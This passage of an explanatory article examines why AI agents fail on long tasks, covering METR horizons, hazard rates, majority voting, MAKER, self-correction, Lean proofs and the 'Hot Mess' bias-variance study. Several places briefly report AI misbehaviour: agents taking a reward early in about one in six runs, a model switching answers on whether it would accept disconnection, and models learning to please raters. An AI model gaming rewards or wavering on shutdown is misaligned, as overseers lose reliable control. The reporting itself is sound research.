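| 1 minute | 99.5% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 9% |

At 40 hours, the logistic curve gives almost ten times the success rate of the Weibull curve, and neither is close to Ord's original prediction. The curves also differ on very short tasks, where the Weibull curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, about half the logistic curve's figure. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted separately to all the results. Ord reports a 99% horizon twenty times shorter with the Weibull curve than with the logistic, and concludes that horizons at high reliability are deeply uncertain.

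METR reads both horizons off a single fitted logistic curve, so the κ of 0.67 is not independent evidence for a falling hazard rate. The calculation converts the slope of that curve, β, into a κ about 0.82 times as large. Any agent with a β below about 1.2 would appear to have a falling hazard rate by this method, even if nobody had checked its success rate on tasks about 25 minutes long.

The slope is uncertain. Zhao fitted logistic curves to two releases of METR's data and obtained a β for GPT-5 of 1.11 from the older release and 0.79 from the newer one. The same conversion gives κ values of 0.91 and 0.65. The 50% horizon has also changed, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now lists it as 3 hours 23 minutes. These estimates are unstable partly because METR's original data contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, as the forum post *How to game the METR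 plot* points out.

### Different tasks, not different moments

A survival curve in a medical trial follows the same patients through time. METR's curve uses different tasks at each length, so its value at two hours comes from two-hour tasks and its value at four hours comes from four-hour tasks. An agent that failed a four-hour task may have failed in the first minute. To interpret κ as a change in the risk of failure during a run, we have to assume that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours.

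A mix of easy and hard tasks makes the hazard rate appear to fall even when it is constant within every task, as the earlier example with two error rates showed. The effect can be large enough to explain Hamilton's results. Zhao simulated tasks whose hazard rates were constant within each task but differed between tasks, then fitted one Weibull curve to all of them. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the values for leading agents.

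The risk may also actually fall during a run. An agent that misreads its instructions will probably fail whatever it does afterwards, so the risk may be highest at the start. Hamilton suggests that humans rarely fail late in a task if they understood it well enough to get through the first few minutes. Agents may also learn as they work, for example how a program is organised, or get better at repairing mistakes once they have written some tests.

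An agent can fix some of its mistakes, and METR scores only the final result, so the hazard rate on its curve combines the chance of making a mistake with the chance of never fixing it. If longer tasks leave more time to fix mistakes, the curve can flatten even though the agent makes them just as often.

### What repeated runs add

METR's data contain several attempts by each agent at the same task, so Zhao could apply the two-run test described earlier. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent should succeed on both of two attempts at a task as often as it succeeds on a single attempt at a task twice as long, or more than twice as long if the rate falls during the task.

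For GPT-5 in the older data release, two successes at a given task length were as common as one success at 1.23 times that length (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45), well below the ratio of two that a constant hazard rate would produce. The other four leading models in that release also had intervals entirely below two. Across both releases and a wide range of checks, no model had an interval entirely above two, where a falling hazard rate would put the ratio.

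Under Zhao's assumptions, the repeated runs don't support a hazard rate that falls as a task goes on, and for the leading models in the older data they count against it. The newer data are less clear. Only five leading models had enough runs from separate batches for the strictest comparison, and three of them had intervals below two. When Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had actual human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval below two.

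Besides independent runs, the test requires long tasks to have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs, the results would look the same as if the hazard rate rose within each task. Zhao can't tell these two explanations apart with METR's data, because METR never gives an agent the same task at two different lengths.

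The results suggest another reading of Ord's subtasks. Suppose that every hour of work has a fixed chance of containing something the agent can't do. Success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the agent would still have a half-life. But luck would play no part in individual runs. The agent would always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, so it would succeed in both of two runs exactly as often as in a single run. GPT-5's factor of 1.23 is much closer to the factor of one that this would give than to the factor of two that a constant rate of random failure would give. This reading also fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail.

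A half-life is therefore a poor guide to whether trying again will help. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already survived, but an agent that has failed a task three times probably can't do it.

### Splitting a plan among fresh agents

*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is "strictly worse" than letting one agent retry the whole plan. It assumes that κ is 0.70 and that an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. One such agent completes a 160-hour plan 16.1% of the time. If ten fresh agents each take a 16-hour piece, each succeeds 69.4% of the time, so all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time (0.694^10). If one agent instead attempts the whole plan ten times, it has an 82.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

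According to the post, splitting the task does worse because every fresh agent starts again at the high initial hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, splitting would make no difference. Each of ten agents would complete its piece 75.8% of the time, and all ten would succeed 6.25% of the time, the same as one agent working alone.

The argument fails if the falling hazard rate comes from a mix of easy and hard tasks. In the earlier example, half of all tasks have a 0.1% error rate per step, the other half have 2%, and the rate never changes within a task. Using the overall success curve to estimate the best way to do a 500-step task, as the post does, would then give badly wrong estimates.

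| Strategy | Estimate from the overall curve | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 30% | 30% |
| Five fresh agents, 100 steps each | 4% | 30% |
| One agent, up to ten attempts | 97% | 50% |

Splitting a task does no harm here, because the pieces share the task's difficulty. The 4% estimate assumes that each piece is a new draw from the whole mix of tasks. Retrying helps much less than expected for the same reason. Ten attempts nearly always complete an easy task but almost never a hard one.

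The post's argument works better if agents learn during a run. A fresh agent that doesn't inherit what the previous one learned will repeat its early mistakes. How much is lost then depends on what the previous agent can pass on, such as notes, tests or working code, and κ doesn't measure that. If most failures come from misreading the instructions, a fresh start could help or hurt, since the new agent may read them correctly or misread them.

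The comparison is also uneven, because it allows retries of the whole plan but not of the pieces. The post calculates that a chain of ten 16-hour jobs, each retried until it succeeds, would almost certainly finish after about 230 hours of work. With the same κ, retrying the entire 160-hour plan until it succeeds would take almost 1,000 hours on average. So even if the hazard rate does fall, splitting the work is more than four times as efficient, provided somebody can tell whether each piece is right. The post describes a market of separate agents trading without a common plan, but the arithmetic is the same for one project with ten checkpoints.

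These objections also weaken the post's forecast that month-long autonomous plans will stay below 50% reliability until about January 2029. The post treats κ as a property of how current models are built, but if κ partly reflects the mix of tasks in METR's suite, it could change without any change in the agents. The date also depends on horizons doubling every seven months, and recent growth has been faster.

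### Looking inside runs

Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to find out whether the risk of failure changes during it. Zhao proposes giving agents the first part of a task, then a longer part, then the whole, with many runs of each. The share of runs that fail in each added part would give the hazard rate for that task, unaffected by differences between tasks. Planting errors at chosen points would show how much recovery contributes.

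A falling failure rate could mean that the agent improved or just that the later parts of the task were easier. Researchers could tell which by giving a fresh agent a task with the first half already done correctly, and comparing it with an agent that had done the first half itself. If the experienced agent failed less often, it must have gained something from the earlier work.

Nobody seems to have run this full set of experiments on realistic tasks. The closest controlled evidence is the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which every turn had the same form. The models' error rate rose in later turns even when they had made no earlier mistakes. But a model learns little from adding numbers that would make later turns easier, so the result may not carry over to a programming project.

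Records of real failures suggest that the risk is higher early in a run. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. They also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found the same pattern of early errors and late symptoms. If the risk were constant and failures were rare, faults would be spread almost evenly through the runs, and the median would be near 50%. A constant risk could produce a median of 18% only if about 98% of runs failed.

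Early faults don't establish that the risk falls within a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks would also produce them, because runs on hard tasks go wrong quickly. An agent that gets stuck may continue for a long time, which makes the original fault look earlier as a share of the run. Many of the runs were also short. In the larger of the two main groups, the median run had nine steps, so 18% of the way through is the second step. Failures alone also aren't enough to calculate a hazard rate, which depends on how many runs passed the same point safely.

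Some failures don't begin with an agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs by one hand-built team of agents and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. On a curve of success against task length, these runs would look like ordinary failures.

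Researchers can estimate the hazard rate at each step if they record when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did so for 84,540 runs of a task in which agents could take a reward early or wait for up to 20 steps. Agents took the reward early in about one in six runs. However, this measures resistance to temptation, not the accuracy of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that the same statistics could handle several kinds of failure at once, and that the obstacle is the data. Evaluations seldom record each attempt in enough detail to show when and how it failed.

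## How can a long chain be kept correct?

Engineers had to deal with compounding errors long before language models existed. Early electronic computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail during a calculation. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) showed that redundancy can make a machine reliable even though its parts are not, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and independently of one another.

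Von Neumann's example of the problem is a memory unit that holds a yes-or-no value and has a small chance of accidentally flipping it in each cycle. If that chance is 1%, the unit has only a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles, and this keeps falling toward 50% with more cycles.

### Majority votes

The remedy is to give the same input to three copies of the machine and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) and all three with probability η³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

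3η² − 2η³.

For an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.03%, or roughly one error in 3,400 steps instead of one in 100. The chance of completing a 1,000-step chain correctly rises from 0.004% with one copy to 74%.

Majority voting among three copies helps much less when errors are common. It cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%, but a 40% error rate only to 35%. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

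In von Neumann's machines, the part that counted the votes could fail too. If it fails with probability ε, the error rate after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below one sixth, repeated voting keeps the error rate near a stable level (about 10% if ε is 8%). At one sixth or above, the error rate drifts towards one half however many times the machine votes. Von Neumann's full construction needs ε below 0.73%, because most parts of a real circuit combine different signals instead of comparing copies of one. Errors accumulate in those parts, and voting has to remove them faster.

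The construction also roughly triples the number of parts for each additional layer of the circuit, so twenty layers would multiply the number by about 3.5 billion. Von Neumann called this impractical and proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires, with special parts that restore the majority value when some wires go wrong. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), his design replaces a circuit of n perfect parts with one whose size grows in proportion to n log n.

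An ordinary program can count a language model's votes and will almost never miscount, so ε is close to zero. Making the copies' errors independent is harder. Suppose each copy errs on 1% of steps, but a tenth of those errors are shared, so that every copy makes the same mistake on one step in a thousand. With three copies voting, the chance of completing 1,000 steps then falls from 74% to 29%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 37%.

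### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, MAKER. The models in Apple's study had failed on much smaller towers. A model working alone with an error rate of one in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes on the 20-disk puzzle.

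MAKER splits the task into single moves and makes separate calls to the model for each one. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions, which the software passes to the next call. The model never sees the rest of the history, so it cannot pick up a pattern of errors from it.

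For each move, the software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence in which the rival wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

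p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is 99% accurate and the winning answer leads by three votes, the odds that it is correct are 99³ to 1, or about one wrong decision in 970,000. The table shows the lead that gives a 90% chance of completing the chain without an error.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead needed, 1,000 steps | Lead needed, 20-disk tower | Average votes per step, 20-disk tower |
|---|---|---|---|
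| 60% | 23 | 40 | about 200 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | about 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | about 4 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | about 3 |

Making the chain about a thousand times longer at most doubles the required lead. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s, much like the size of von Neumann's circuits. The votes on a single step can run at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

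The savings depend on voting after very few steps. If three copies each work through 100 steps at 99% accuracy per step, at least two of them finish with the right answer only 30% of the time, compared with 37% for one copy. If they vote after every step, they succeed 97% of the time. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a million-step task at the same accuracy costs about 9% more with ten steps per call than with one. It costs about twice as much with a hundred steps per call and more than 10,000 times as much with a thousand, because the model hardly ever produces the same correct sequence often enough to win the vote.

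The system also rejects suspicious answers before they count as votes, namely those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Short answers were wrong about once in a thousand times, but the error rate rose to about 10% once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. Long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong far more often when the system counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

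Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost more overall. The run needed at least three million accepted answers, and every move was correct. A few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

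The researchers were testing whether a language model can carry out a very long procedure, though the paper acknowledges that a short program could solve the same puzzle. They showed that it can, but one successful run doesn't establish how often the system would succeed. The puzzle is also unusually well suited to the method. Its strategy is known in advance, a short list of disk positions contains everything the next call needs, and every move has one right answer, which is nearly always the model's most likely output. Comparing flights has most of these features, but finding an unfamiliar fault in a large program has few.

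The paper separates "insights", such as finding a plan, from execution. MAKER received its plan in the prompt. The researchers have begun testing a version that also votes on how to split a problem into parts. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, where a proposed split is much easier to check than it would be for a business plan.

### When voting hardly helps

Voting helped far less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. On each turn, they sampled several answers from Gemma3-12B and kept the most common one, using enough samples to match the number of tokens that written reasoning would have used. Voting improved the results only slightly, and by less than written reasoning or a larger model did.

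They voted on every turn, with only one or two words to add each time, so the length of the steps can't explain the difference from MAKER. More likely, all the samples read the same long history, including any earlier mistakes, and answered without reasoning first. Voting removes only the part of the error that varies between attempts, so if the most likely answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more likely to choose it. MAKER gives the model a short, fresh input and room to reason.

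### Can a model correct itself?

Having one model check its own work takes less compute. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found that, on a test with definite right answers, asking models to reflect on their first answers lowered the accuracy of four of them by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. The models could still partly tell which answers were wrong, since they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones.

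As the recovery formula implies, a model can revise wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones and still lose accuracy if it starts with many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose it has answered 800 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and it revises 2% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It makes 16 right answers wrong. It also changes 20 wrong answers, but if only a third of those changes are correct, it gains about seven right answers. Its accuracy falls from 80% to about 79%.

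Reinforcement learning can train a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In some of those attempts, the model makes a mistake, writes something like "wait, that can't be right" and tries again. Because the whole attempt is rewarded, this backtracking also becomes more likely, even though nobody has written an example of it for the model to copy.

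Sinha and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kumar and co-authors that uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists this among several methods that improve self-correction in practice. Models with the newer training can do much better on the running-sum task. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a handful of numbers in one turn without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, could add more than 100. But R1 could also write out its working, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from backtracking.

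### How often models notice their errors

Researchers usually measure self-correction with planted errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models could recover from errors planted in their mathematical reasoning, even if they had not been trained as reasoning models. They sometimes pointed out the mistake and sometimes continued correctly without mentioning it.

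Models correct errors less reliably when the errors appear to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects an error in its own output with how often it corrects the same error when it appears to come from someone else. The shortfall, which the paper calls a blind spot, was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across 14 open models it averaged 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. Adding "Wait" after the error cut that average by 89.3%, to about 7%, so the models must have been able to correct most of these errors but rarely did so unprompted.

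*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested a range of current reasoning models by altering their written reasoning. The models noticed only a modest share of the changes, and only when the researchers had warned them that there might be some. They were no better at spotting changes in their own reasoning than in another model's, and they usually couldn't say where a change was. This is compatible with the blind spot, because a model doesn't look for problems when it is simply continuing its text, but may treat that text like any other when told to look for them.

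A model's internal activity can reveal more than its text about whether its reasoning is correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity. Given one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, the classifier identified which was correct 95% of the time. It scored 79% after only the first step, while a classifier that read the text scored 59%. Yet the models rated their confidence in the incorrect chains at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones.

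The researchers tried four ways of using this signal to fix the errors, and all four failed. In one, they generated several chains and had the classifier choose the best. Knowing that a chain is probably wrong doesn't supply a correct one. The signal may also mostly identify problems that are hard for the model, in which case the other attempts will probably be wrong too.

A model may fail to correct an error even after it has been found. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 15,200 chains of reasoning by four small open models and concluded that self-correction fails mainly because models don't notice errors while they reason. Inserting a statement of low confidence steered them away from wrong paths, so the paper recommends leaving detection to an outside monitor. But even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer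 than 40% of the problems. For models this small, a perfect monitor would still leave most errors uncorrected. Larger models probably correct more, though the GPT-5 web-browsing agent mentioned earlier resolved only a third of its errors.

### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics is a severe test of long chains, because one false step can invalidate a proof of any length. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction that the error also broke. OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell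 University, told Retraction Watch that it was not surprising for one error to spread this way, and that there were probably more to find.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about the Lean proof language, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence that Lean prevented errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have landed in a manuscript without Lean code more than half the time.

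The better reason for confidence is that Lean checks every step of a proof. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof breaks an argument into parts small enough for a program to check against the basic rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and the model has to try again. The model's error rate then affects how many attempts the proof takes, but the finished proof is correct however long it is.

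In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If each line of a proof that long had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would be free of errors about once in 440,000 tries. A 95% chance of an error-free proof would require an error rate below one in 250 million lines. A language model doesn't need to be that accurate if a program checks every line.

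Such checking used to take far more work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has roughly 500,000 lines. AI produced the much longer proof of Fermat's theorem in 11 days. Comparing line counts exaggerates the difference, because AI often writes more than it needs to. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that was later pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Still, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

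Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in the code, but somebody still has to check that this is the intended statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any power n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

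The statement checked in Lean can also be true but weaker than the paper's claim. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it had.

Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof, but it can still take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistaken definition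 would probably have made it false.

### Where these methods fail

Shared errors weaken all of these methods except a checker that works by different rules from the model. Even Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and such a bug affects every proof that relies on Lean. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models. Either might help when a particular wording causes the mistake, but not when every model reads the same wrong figure on an invoice. A unanimous vote would then make the error look certain.

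An agent has to check an action that cannot be undone before taking it. It can vote on a payment several times and send it once, just as MAKER decides on a move before passing on the new positions. But some mistakes show up only after the action, such as when a customer replies that the order was for somebody else, and backtracking then doesn't recover the payment. Sinha and colleagues therefore call self-correction promising for tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

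Cost limits how much anyone checks. An ordinary machine ran out of memory when the post's author tried to check the Fermat proof, so Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is affordable for a famous theorem. Human checking is much more expensive: if an expert needs ten minutes per step, a thousand steps take about a month of full-time work. Checking a random half of the steps halves the work, but it catches at most half of the errors and so at most doubles the horizon.

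Some work has no reliable check. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* also gave models a subjective task, rating film reviews, and they revised wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, so they were poor at picking out which answers needed revision. Voting is difficult too, since two good essays will not match word for word, and a model that judges whether they agree can make mistakes. The work METR's agents did badly, such as designing useful new tests, is mostly of this kind. Developers can still train a model on ratings of such work from people or another model, but the trained model then learns to produce what the raters approve of, including any errors they miss.

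## Are failures on long chains random or systematic?

Voting and retrying remove mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes that a model makes every time. How much they help on long tasks therefore depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Researchers have tried to find out by giving models the same task many times and comparing the results.

### Two parts of an error

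Suppose three models each answer the same multiple-choice question ten times, and the right answer is A.

| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 46% |
| Third | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

These numbers come from writing each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The first model's average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), and the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance between the two, 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and their average. The squared bias and the variance add up to the total error, the average squared distance between the individual answers and the right one.

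Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that is due to variance. The first two models are wrong equally often, but the first has lower error-incoherence because it usually makes the same mistake. The third model has by far the highest error-incoherence even though it is nearly always right, because the measure does not depend on the size of the total error.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would have succeeded on an independent second try. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, equals p. The same meaning holds for a set of tasks, where error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error.

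### What accumulation predicts

Random errors build up over a long run unless something corrects them, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). But systematic errors can build up faster. Suppose each step moves a system off course by a constant push b, plus a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. After n steps the pushes add up to nb, so the squared bias is n²b². The random amounts partly cancel, and their variance is nσ². The variance share is therefore

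nσ² / (nσ² + n²b²) = 1 / (1 + nb²/σ²).

With b = 0.1 and σ = 1, the push at each step is a tenth the size of the noise, but variance still falls from 80% of the error at 25 steps to 50% at 100 and 20% at 400. Variance and squared bias are equal when n = σ²/b², so a push ten times smaller would move that point from 100 steps to 10,000. A system's failures can therefore look random in every test people run and still be systematic on a much longer job.

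The table compares this case with three variations.

| Steps | Constant push | Push, with a tenth of the deviation corrected at each step | Push, with the deviation growing by a tenth at each step | No push, but every run starts 10 units off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 86% | 85% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% | 83% | 50% |
| 400 | 20% | 84% | 83% | 80% |

Correction stops both parts of the error from growing. The total levels off at about 6.3, whereas without correction it reaches 2,000 after 400 steps. If the system corrected half of its deviation at each step, the total would settle at about 1.4, and 97% of it would be variance. So a high variance share can indicate that correction is working well. This assumes that the system steers back towards the right course. If it instead steers towards a line ten units off course in the direction of the push, variance makes up only about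 4% of the error.

Amplification has almost the same effect on the random and systematic shares of the error but the opposite effect on the total, which passes a billion after 100 steps. The earliest deviations account for most of the later error, and their random and systematic parts grow at the same rate, so the proportions hardly change.

The variance share rises with length only in the last column, where every attempt begins with the same mistake, such as a misreading of the instructions, and random errors gradually outgrow it. Accumulation alone therefore doesn't predict that failures become more random as chains get longer, so whether they do has to be measured.

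### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues, most of them in or advising a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, did the measuring in the summer of 2025. They tested three leading reasoning models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which go up to 32 billion parameters. There were four kinds of existing test:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions;
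- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from which they took 5,700 questions;
- SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 real software problems, using up to 250 messages and an hour for each;
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

They collected at least 30 samples for each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten sets of example questions before the real one and sampled three answers with each set, so some of the variance comes from changes to the prompt. In a check with 100 samples per question, the averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 samples, but the estimates for single questions did not.

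The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the measure, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave the right answer. The leading models could express doubt by stating a probability for each option. For the software tasks in SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of the program's automatic tests passed after each attempt, so error-incoherence there is the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent repeated the whole task.

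The researchers sorted the questions by each model's average reasoning length or number of actions and divided them into equal groups. In all of these settings, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. Qwen3 models of all sizes followed almost the same line, even though the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

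When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers from one sample to the next. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. They also asked the safety questions without answer options and used another model to turn each reply into a point in space, with similar replies close together. The replies were generally more spread out after longer reasoning, which means they varied more, but without a right answer there is no bias to compare that variance with.

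### Is it length or difficulty?

Models reason for longer about harder questions, and they were less accurate on the questions with long reasoning. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, called the result trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes but that nothing suggests they would cause more consistent misbehaviour.

A model could fail a hard question by giving the same wrong answer every time, which would count as bias. On any single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence falls as the model fails more often, so lower accuracy could easily have produced the opposite trend.

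Difficulty can still explain the result in another way. A model that answers quickly and wrongly may put most of its probability on one wrong answer, whereas a model that reasons for a long time may spread its probability over several answers. Mistakes in the answer key would add to the pattern, because a model that always gives the correct answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong every time, which counts as bias. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and all other errors are random. If the random error rate is 2% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, variance makes up about half of the error on the easy questions and 94% on the hard ones. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the answer keys had no mistakes.

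To control for difficulty, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question or task. They split the samples for each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length, and the runs for each software task at that task's median number of actions. On both tests, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. The model determined how long each attempt was, and an attempt may run long because the model has hit a contradiction or can't choose between two answers. In that case, the uncertainty causes the length. The questions could also produce the pattern if a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the four options, while a long one can be made for any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more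 varied answers whichever model was reasoning.

Another experiment in the paper tests the effect of length more directly. AI companies let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Raising the budget improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. By contrast, errors were much more random in attempts that happened to run long. If length caused this randomness, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because the models backtrack and correct themselves more, though the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

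The researchers looked for signs of such correction in Qwen3 by counting how often "Wait" appeared in its written reasoning. On GPQA, the word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models wrote "Wait" more often, perhaps because they were rechecking their work too much.

### Averaging many answers

To test how averaging affects bias and variance, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities from E answers at a time and treated each average as a single answer. For E up to 32, the variance shrank in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts.

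If a single answer's error is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers reduces variance to 3% of the remaining error. The total error falls by only a little under half, because averaging leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for many agents, since an agent usually can't return the world to its earlier state and act again.

### Do larger models fail more randomly?

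The results for model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions and more random on the hardest group, although the researchers call this last trend noisy. Both bias and variance shrank as models grew, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly, so it made up a larger share of the error. For example, if a larger model cuts bias from 40 to 20 and variance from 40 to 30, variance rises from 50% of the error to 60%.

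The researchers repeated the test with two other open model families, Gemma3 and Llama3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3. The original abstract said that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". The forum post calls this technically true but selective, because Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

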